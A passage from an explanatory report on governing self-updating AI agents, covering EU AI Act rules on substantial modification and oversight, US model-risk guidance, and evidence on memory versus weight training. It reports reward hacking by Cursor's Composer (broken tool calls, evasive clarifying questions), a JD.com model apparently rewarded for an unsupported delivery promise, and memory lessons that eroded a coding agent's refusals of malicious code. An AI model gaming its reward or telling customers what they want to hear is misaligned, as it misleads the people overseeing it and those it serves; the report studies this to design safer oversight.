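*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* calls this unresolved because the Act doesn't specify how precisely a provider must describe the changes. "The agent may change its instructions if it passes our tests" is probably too vague to determine anything in advance. A list of every permitted threshold would be much safer, but most improvements to a language-model agent can't be listed this way. Under the Act, the European Commission must write guidelines on substantial modification, which could settle how much detail is enough.

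It is also unclear when a change "affects" compliance. On a broad reading, any change that noticeably alters accuracy might qualify, since accuracy is one of the Act's requirements. On a narrower reading, a change would qualify only if it put compliance in doubt. The broad reading would place a much heavier burden on a provider that retrains an agent every week.

It is also unclear whether an agent with fixed weights "continues to learn" when it changes only its instructions or memory. Such changes can have lasting effects on behaviour, so it would be odd to exclude them. The answer may matter little for reassessment, because Article 3(23) excludes planned changes from its definition of substantial modification. But it matters for the Act's rule on feedback loops, which applies only to systems that continue to learn.

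The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in 2026, postponed the high-risk requirements. They apply to credit assessment from 2 December 2027 (Akhtyamov) and to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws from 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

### Logs, human oversight and feedback loops

Declaring a change in advance spares the provider a new assessment, but the updated system must still meet the Act's other requirements.

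Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, partly to help identify when the system may present a risk or may have undergone a substantial modification. A log of an agent's decisions is of limited use for this unless it identifies the version that made each one. Akhtyamov therefore proposes storing the model's fingerprint and the version of the rule with every decision, alongside the tamper-evident record of updates. He didn't test storing the fingerprint with each decision, because his simulation contained no language model.

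Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee the system while it is in use. They need to understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, and be able to override or stop it. The article doesn't expressly require a person to approve each update, so a provider could argue that an automatic gate is enough. Even then, staff would at least need to know about changes that affect what they should check, because they can't oversee an agent properly if they know only how last month's version behaved.

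Under Article 15(4), the provider of a system that learns from the consequences of its own decisions must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence the data the system later uses. The provider must also take measures against any such feedback loops.

A lender can create this problem by reviewing some decisions more often than others, as in Akhtyamov's simulation, where most wrongly cleared cases went unnoticed. In one group of runs without the gate, the agent ended up missing an average of 79.7% of the cases it should have flagged, while its false alarm rate looked ideal. Reviewing more of the cleared cases would presumably help by revealing mistakes that the agent's ordinary feedback leaves out.

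### One update to a credit-screening agent

Akhtyamov's simulated agent flags politicians and certain others who own at least 25% of a company applying for a loan. If it does nothing else, it may fall outside the high-risk category, because that category concerns the creditworthiness of individuals. But suppose the lender also relies on the flags when it assesses individual borrowers, so that the Act applies.

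A politician owns 40% of a holding company, which owns half of the company that submitted the application. The agent counts only the first stake, 40%, and flags the case. The financial regulator then decides that lenders should multiply the stakes along the ownership chain. The politician's effective stake is 40% of 50%, or 20%, so the agent should now clear the case. The proposed update replaces the old calculation with the new one.

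Akhtyamov argues that the provider could have declared this update in advance by restricting the agent to a fixed set of edits and a fixed library of checks. The technical documentation would list the edits, the checks and the rule for admitting a change. In his simulation, the library contained two ways of measuring ownership and seven possible thresholds, and the agent dealt with five types of alert. If the agent could use any combination, there would be 2 × 7 × 2⁵ = 448 configurations, few enough for the provider to test them all before the initial assessment.

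The list alone wouldn't make the changes safe, because in 14 of the 448 configurations the agent doesn't respond to any type of alert and flags nobody. The provider would therefore also have to declare the admission test and the minimum performance. The provider couldn't know in advance which configuration a future ruling would make correct, so someone would have to use the ruling to write new answers for the test cases.

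The table applies the same reasoning to other updates. The answers are interpretations of the Act, and an authority might disagree with them.

| Update | Could the provider declare it in advance? |
|---|---|
| Raise the ownership threshold from 25% to 30% | Probably, if 30% is on the declared list |
| Multiply stakes along the chain | Probably, if the declared library contains this calculation |
| Add an instruction that a language model composed freely | Unsettled. The provider can describe the procedure and the tests, but not the instruction |
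| Fine-tune the model on analysts' decisions | Unsettled. The provider can declare the data, method and limits, but can't predict every change in behaviour |
| Move to a new model when the supplier withdraws the old one | Possibly, if the provider planned the replacement and its tests. If not, a new assessment is necessary if the move affects compliance |
| Use the flags to set interest rates | Probably not, because this would change the system's purpose |

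The two unsettled updates matter most for self-improving agents. A provider could argue that it had determined the change in advance by fixing the procedure, the tests and the limits on performance. An authority could reply that a procedure that can produce almost any instruction doesn't determine the change. The provider would have a stronger argument if it allowed the model to edit only certain instructions and declared separate performance limits for different groups of borrowers.

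Akhtyamov's proposal lacks that last kind of protection. He acknowledges that his design does not include the bias monitoring that the Act also requires, and that his data contained no protected characteristics such as ethnicity. An update could therefore pass his gate while making the agent worse for one group of applicants. He describes his comparison with the Act as a design argument, not a legal opinion, and no supervisor has reviewed it.

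### US banking guidance leaves agents out

A US bank using the same kind of agent would find much less guidance on how to change it. From 2011, American banks relied mainly on SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter on managing the risks of models. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators replaced it with SR 26-2. A footnote in this *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still applies to traditional statistical models and other kinds of AI.

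This could leave part of a lending decision outside the guidance. If a statistical model calculates an applicant's credit score and an agent reads the score and drafts the decision, the guidance covers the scoring model but not the agent. The agent could change every week while the scoring model, which is better understood, received most of the scrutiny.

According to the same footnote, a bank's own risk management should still determine suitable controls for tools outside the guidance. Even for models within its scope, the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. But they may act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or unsafe practices. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

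A bank could nevertheless borrow several of its principles for an agent. The Federal Reserve generally expects banks to validate a model before first using it, and says that the timing and frequency of validation depend partly on how often and how much the model changes. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before validation is complete, it should tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. If the credit-screening agent needed an urgent update, for example, the bank could send every case the update affects to an analyst until testing is finished.

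The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get changes made. A second language model may be able to criticise an update, but it has no influence unless the bank lets it block updates. Even then, it may make the same mistakes as the first model, so the bank would still need people who understand the agent and can stop a release.

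None of these principles specifies how much an agent may change before the bank must validate it again. Akhtyamov thinks this gap strengthens the case for his harness-only design, but he accepts that the US guidance doesn't endorse that design. He also reports that the agencies have announced they will issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

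## Do the weights need to change at all?

The lesson about lost parcels fits in one sentence, which the refund agent can follow as soon as someone adds it to the instructions. Training the lesson into the weights takes longer and may disturb other behaviour. Some researchers still think a deployed agent should never stop learning from its experience, which usually means training. Others would leave the model fixed and change only the text around it. A compromise is to change the text first and the weights later.

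### The case for continual learning

In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) object to what they call "train-then-fix", in which developers train a system, freeze it, and retrain it once its performance has dropped too far. They use Abel and colleagues' definition, under which a reinforcement learning problem is continual if the best agents for it never stop learning. A program that has solved checkers can stop learning, but they argue that most deployed agents can't, because the world keeps changing and is too complex for any model to represent fully.

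Behdin and colleagues list four sources of change, and the refund agent faces all of them. Its own decisions change which claims customers make. Outside conditions change, for example when the courier starts recording deliveries differently. The retailer changes its goals, as when it cuts the returns period to 30 days. New situations also arise that the training data didn't cover, such as a new kind of fraud. If the agent still receives a reward that shows how well it is doing, Behdin and colleagues see little reason to ignore that reward.

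One of their examples is the ride-hailing service Lyft, which in 2021 introduced a system that matched drivers with riders and learned from the results as it ran. Each match moves a driver, which changes the matches available next. Lyft's researchers credited the system with more than $30 million in extra revenue a year and shorter waits for riders. The company first compared it with the old system by alternating between the two in live use. But the system only chose matches, so its success is weak evidence about agents that write text and call tools.

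The argument applies only where the reward can be trusted, as Behdin and colleagues acknowledge. For the refund agent, the payment ledger is a trustworthy source of reward for amounts and accounts, but customer satisfaction is not. The argument also doesn't establish that the weights have to change. Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining can count as continual learning if the agent decides when to retrain, and that learning from text in the prompt might count too. An agent that keeps adding to a memory could therefore meet their standard for continual learning without any training.

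### The case for leaving the model alone

*AGENT GYM* (Ghiasnezhad Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google Cloud framework that doesn't change the agent. A separate layer checks the agent's output against a list of correction rules. Ordinary code tests whether a rule applies, so the same output always triggers the same rule. The correction either sets a field to a known value or has a language model rewrite particular fields. For the refund agent, a rule might change the decision to "decline" whenever the agent approves an ordinary return after day 30.

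An expert describes a mistake in plain language, and the system drafts a rule and checks how the rule would affect other cases. The rule takes effect only after the expert approves it. Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues argue that such corrections are immediate, editable and reversible, and that a company can remove data without retraining a model. The system also keeps the agent's original answer alongside the corrected one, which would help an auditor.

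The approach suits errors that code can detect in a structured decision. It is less useful when the agent misjudges a blurred photograph of a damaged item, because the output may look the same whether the judgement was right or wrong.

### Changing the harness first and the weights later

Ren and colleagues describe training as a slower but more stable way to consolidate what an agent has learned. This suggests trying a lesson in the harness first, then training it into the weights if it works. The Google Cloud framework similarly has developers periodically build frequent corrections into the agent's permanent logic, with approval from several people.

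The retailer could add the lost-parcel instruction in May, and by autumn it would have thousands of conversations in which the agent followed it. Self-distillation, with the instruction in the teacher's prompt, would then be a natural way to train that behavior into the weights. If the trained agent passed the same tests without the instruction, the retailer could delete it to shorten the prompt.

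This makes sense only for lessons that are likely to last. The agent will probably always need to check the courier's record before paying for a missing parcel, but the retailer might change the 30-day deadline next year. If the deadline is in the instructions, someone can edit it in a minute, but an agent that learned it through training might keep applying the old one. The staged approach is plausible but has little direct evidence, because each study below follows only one of the two routes.

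### What a frozen model can learn from feedback

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested how much an agent can learn through memory alone. They work for The Memory Company and used its product, Spark. In each of 97 tasks, the agent helped a simulated bank customer and succeeded if the bank's database ended up in the right state. The agent could search about 700 policy documents both with and without the memory.

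The agent attempted all 97 tasks four times, finishing each round before starting the next. After each conversation, it could write one rule into its memory in the form "when this happens, do that". In one version, it was told only whether it had succeeded. In another, it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. The researchers then froze the memories built from corrections and gave each model the other's memory. The table shows the average success rate over all four attempts.

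| Model | No memory | Verdicts only | Verdicts and corrections | Other model's memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% | 28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | not tested | 39.7% | 31.4% |

Mistral Large learned much more from corrections than from verdicts. Of the 84 tasks it had never solved without memory, it solved 22 when it received corrections and 5 when it received only verdicts. An agent that receives only a verdict after a failure learns what to avoid but not what to do instead.

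Verdicts seemed to produce more reliable learning than corrections, but the tasks Mistral Large solved with corrections were probably harder. After solving a task, the model solved it again on the next attempt 88% of the time with verdicts and 65% with corrections. Without memory, it could also solve 11 of the 16 tasks it had solved with verdicts, but only 10 of the 32 it had solved with corrections.

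The lessons helped mainly when the agent attempted the same task again. During the first round, the memory collected lessons from earlier tasks, but Mistral Large still solved only 5 tasks with verdicts and 9 with corrections, compared with 6 without memory. Tablan and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark, in which each task tends to depend on its own rule. A retailer with forty similar lost-parcel cases could benefit from such a memory, but the lessons probably wouldn't improve how the agent handles damaged goods.

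The last column of the table suggests that memory has an advantage over training. An operator that replaces its base model has to retrain its adapters but may be able to keep its memory. Mistral Large did better with Sonnet's memory than with its own. However, the lessons in Sonnet's memory came from corrections on the same 97 tasks, so the result doesn't establish that a memory helps a new model with new problems.

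The feedback was also always correct, which a deployed agent can't count on. Each version of the experiment ran only once, and the evidence on weaker feedback comes from one model. Tablan and colleagues measured whether the agent completed tasks and kept completing them, but not whether it kept its other safe behaviour. Even the best result, 39.7%, is far too low for an agent that moves money without supervision.

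### What systems learn from real use

Cursor, which makes a code editor, updates its models' weights based on what its customers do. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes this training for a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes similar training for Composer, a coding agent.

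In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on logs from the Chinese retailer JD.com's shopping agent. *Pioneer Agent* describes the system mentioned earlier that retrains small models on their own failures. AskALCF, the support system at Argonne National Laboratory, changes only its harness.

| System | What changes | How often | Measured benefit | Safety testing |
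|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Weights | Every 1.5 to 2 hours | 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate | None reported |
| Cursor Composer | Weights | Up to every 5 hours | Edits that stayed in the code up 2.28%; dissatisfied replies down 3.13% | Tests for regressions, but no separate safety result |
| JD.com shopping model | Weights | Tested on past logs only | Ranked the purchased item first in 42.1% of sessions, up from 26.8% | None reported |
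| Pioneer Agent | Weights | For each batch of failures; 2 to 30 minutes per training run | Accuracy at identifying users' intentions up from 84.9% to 99.3% | Allows at most two regressions |
| AskALCF | Harness | Three edits accepted | Agreement with experts up from 35 to 40 of 52 cases not used to design the edits | Control cases that should stay the same |

Only the Cursor figures come from live use, and the company reported them itself. For Tab, 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, so if the model had as many chances to make suggestions as before, users accepted about as many. They benefited from having fewer bad suggestions to dismiss.

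A simplified version of Tab's reward is +0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 25%. A retailer could use the same method to set a threshold for doubtful claims. If a correct payment scores +1, an unauthorised one −99 and passing the case to staff 0, paying is worthwhile only when the claim is more than 99% likely to be valid. The retailer would still need to find out afterwards which payments were unauthorised.

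Cursor's Composer model learned to exploit its reward. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Engineers noticed both problems and changed the training. A refund agent could similarly learn to pass difficult claims to staff if handovers carried no penalty.

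Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such behaviour easier to catch, since real users object when an agent fails to help them. That may be true of programmers, who can see that their code hasn't changed, but customers who receive money they aren't owed have no reason to object.

Frequent updates also make testing harder. If the retailer updated its agent every five hours, or about 1,750 times a year, and used the shared 5% error budget described earlier, the last update of the year would need nearly 1,800 fresh cases with no unauthorised refunds.

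At JD.com, the model learned to rank products mostly from customers' purchases. A further stage of self-distillation from customers' remarks mainly improved its replies, raising the share of complaints that a judge model rated as resolved from about 57% to 60%. Asking the original model to reconsider its answers barely improved either its rankings or its handling of complaints. But that model had no memory of past customers, so the comparison doesn't show that training works better than learning through the harness.

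In one of JD.com's published examples, a customer wanted clothes that could arrive the same day, and the original agent offered sets that would arrive the next day. The trained model promised same-day delivery, but its recommendations included two of the same brands. The example gives no evidence that either set could arrive sooner, yet the judge marked the complaint as resolved. If the promise was false, training rewarded the model for telling the customer what they wanted to hear.

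*Pioneer Agent* is more selective about its training data. It groups failures by cause, sets aside those that training can't fix, and tests the deployed model on new examples to confirm that each weakness is real. It then trains the model on corrected failures, similar cases that need a different answer and, if the model had already been fine-tuned, some of its old training data. In its tests, performance improved or stayed level in all seven scenarios, while retraining on everything lowered it by as much as 43 points. However, those scenarios used artificial logs, and the intent-recognition result in the table came from a public dataset.

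At Argonne, experts controlled every change to AskALCF. They accepted three of twelve proposed edits, all three to the part of the system that diagnoses failures rather than to the assistant itself. Jiang and colleagues separately tested a new instruction meant to stop the assistant from asking unnecessary questions. With GPT-5.6, the assistant asked 37 questions across 288 cases, down from 68, but the cases in which it failed to ask a necessary question rose from 17 to 24. Changing a prompt, like training, can therefore fix one problem and worsen another.

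### How the two routes compare

| | Memory and instructions | Weights | Tested side by side? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they can teach | Facts, rules and procedures that fit into words | Also skills that are hard to describe, such as ranking products | Partly |
| Cost | Extra text and searches in each case | Training and storing each version | No known test |
| Reversal | Edit or delete one entry | Restore an old version, or retrain without the bad examples | No known test |
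| Leakage of customers' data | The agent may retrieve an entry while serving someone else | The model may reproduce details after the original data is gone | No known test |
| Review | People can read each entry | People can inspect the training data and test the result | No known test |

Direct comparisons of training with memory or prompting are limited. OpenClaw-RL learned users' preferences faster than memory systems when the users shared a model, but the two approaches were nearly tied when each user had a separate model. In Hübotter and colleagues' programming tests, training on feedback worked better than keeping it in the prompt. Neither experiment involved a company's rules. Training probably works better for skills that nobody can put into words, but a proper test would give a memory system the same purchase records as the JD.com model.

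Tablan and colleagues count the need for new safety tests among the disadvantages of training. Harness changes need such tests too, so training's disadvantage is smaller than it first appears. Memory also adds work to every conversation, because the agent has to search it and read what it finds.

Both routes can expose private information. Spark's instructions tell the agent to save general lessons and leave out names and account numbers, but a model may not always comply. If it saves an account number, staff can search for the entry and delete it. If the model is trained on the number, they may be unable to tell whether it can reproduce it. *Pioneer Agent* always retrains from the original base model, so an operator could delete a customer's conversations and train again without them. An operator that trained each version on top of the last would have to return to the last version trained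 without that customer's data and repeat every later update.

### Are fixed weights safer?

An agent's behaviour can change even if its weights stay fixed. Lessons from ordinary software work made one coding agent much less likely to refuse requests for malicious code. An agent can also lose restrictions held in its memory. Tablan and colleagues cite research by Zahn and Chana in which condensing the text in an agent's context lost 60% of the facts and dropped rules about the agent's behaviour without warning.

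Memory can also change far more often than weights. In the banking experiment, the agent could save a rule after each of 388 conversations without human review. A refund agent that did the same while handling 1,000 requests a day could change its memory 1,000 times a day. Testing each change on 299 cases, the minimum for showing a violation rate below 1%, would take about 300,000 test conversations a day.

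Fixed weights do help with recovery. If the memory causes the harm, removing it should restore the originally tested behaviour, and staff can often find the entry responsible. This is a good reason to prefer harness changes where they are enough. But none of these studies gave one agent the same experience through memory and through training and then compared its safety, so the claim that memory is safer overall remains untested.

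Behdin and colleagues reject the idea that fixed systems are safer, arguing that they get worse as the world changes. They are right that leaving a system unchanged has risks, such as paying refunds under an old returns policy. They also suggest that continual learning may help systems adapt to new regulations. But an agent that learns from rewards has to make some of those refunds before it can learn to stop, whereas a new instruction can take effect before the first one.

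The retailer can update the agent's memory weekly instead of continuously. The agent would save new lessons in a separate store that it couldn't read while serving customers. Each week, staff would remove the bad lessons and send the rest through the admission gate as a single update. When Tablan and colleagues exchanged memories between two models, both improved even though the memories stayed frozen, which suggests that this could work. The agent would learn more slowly, but between updates it would use the memory that the retailer had tested.
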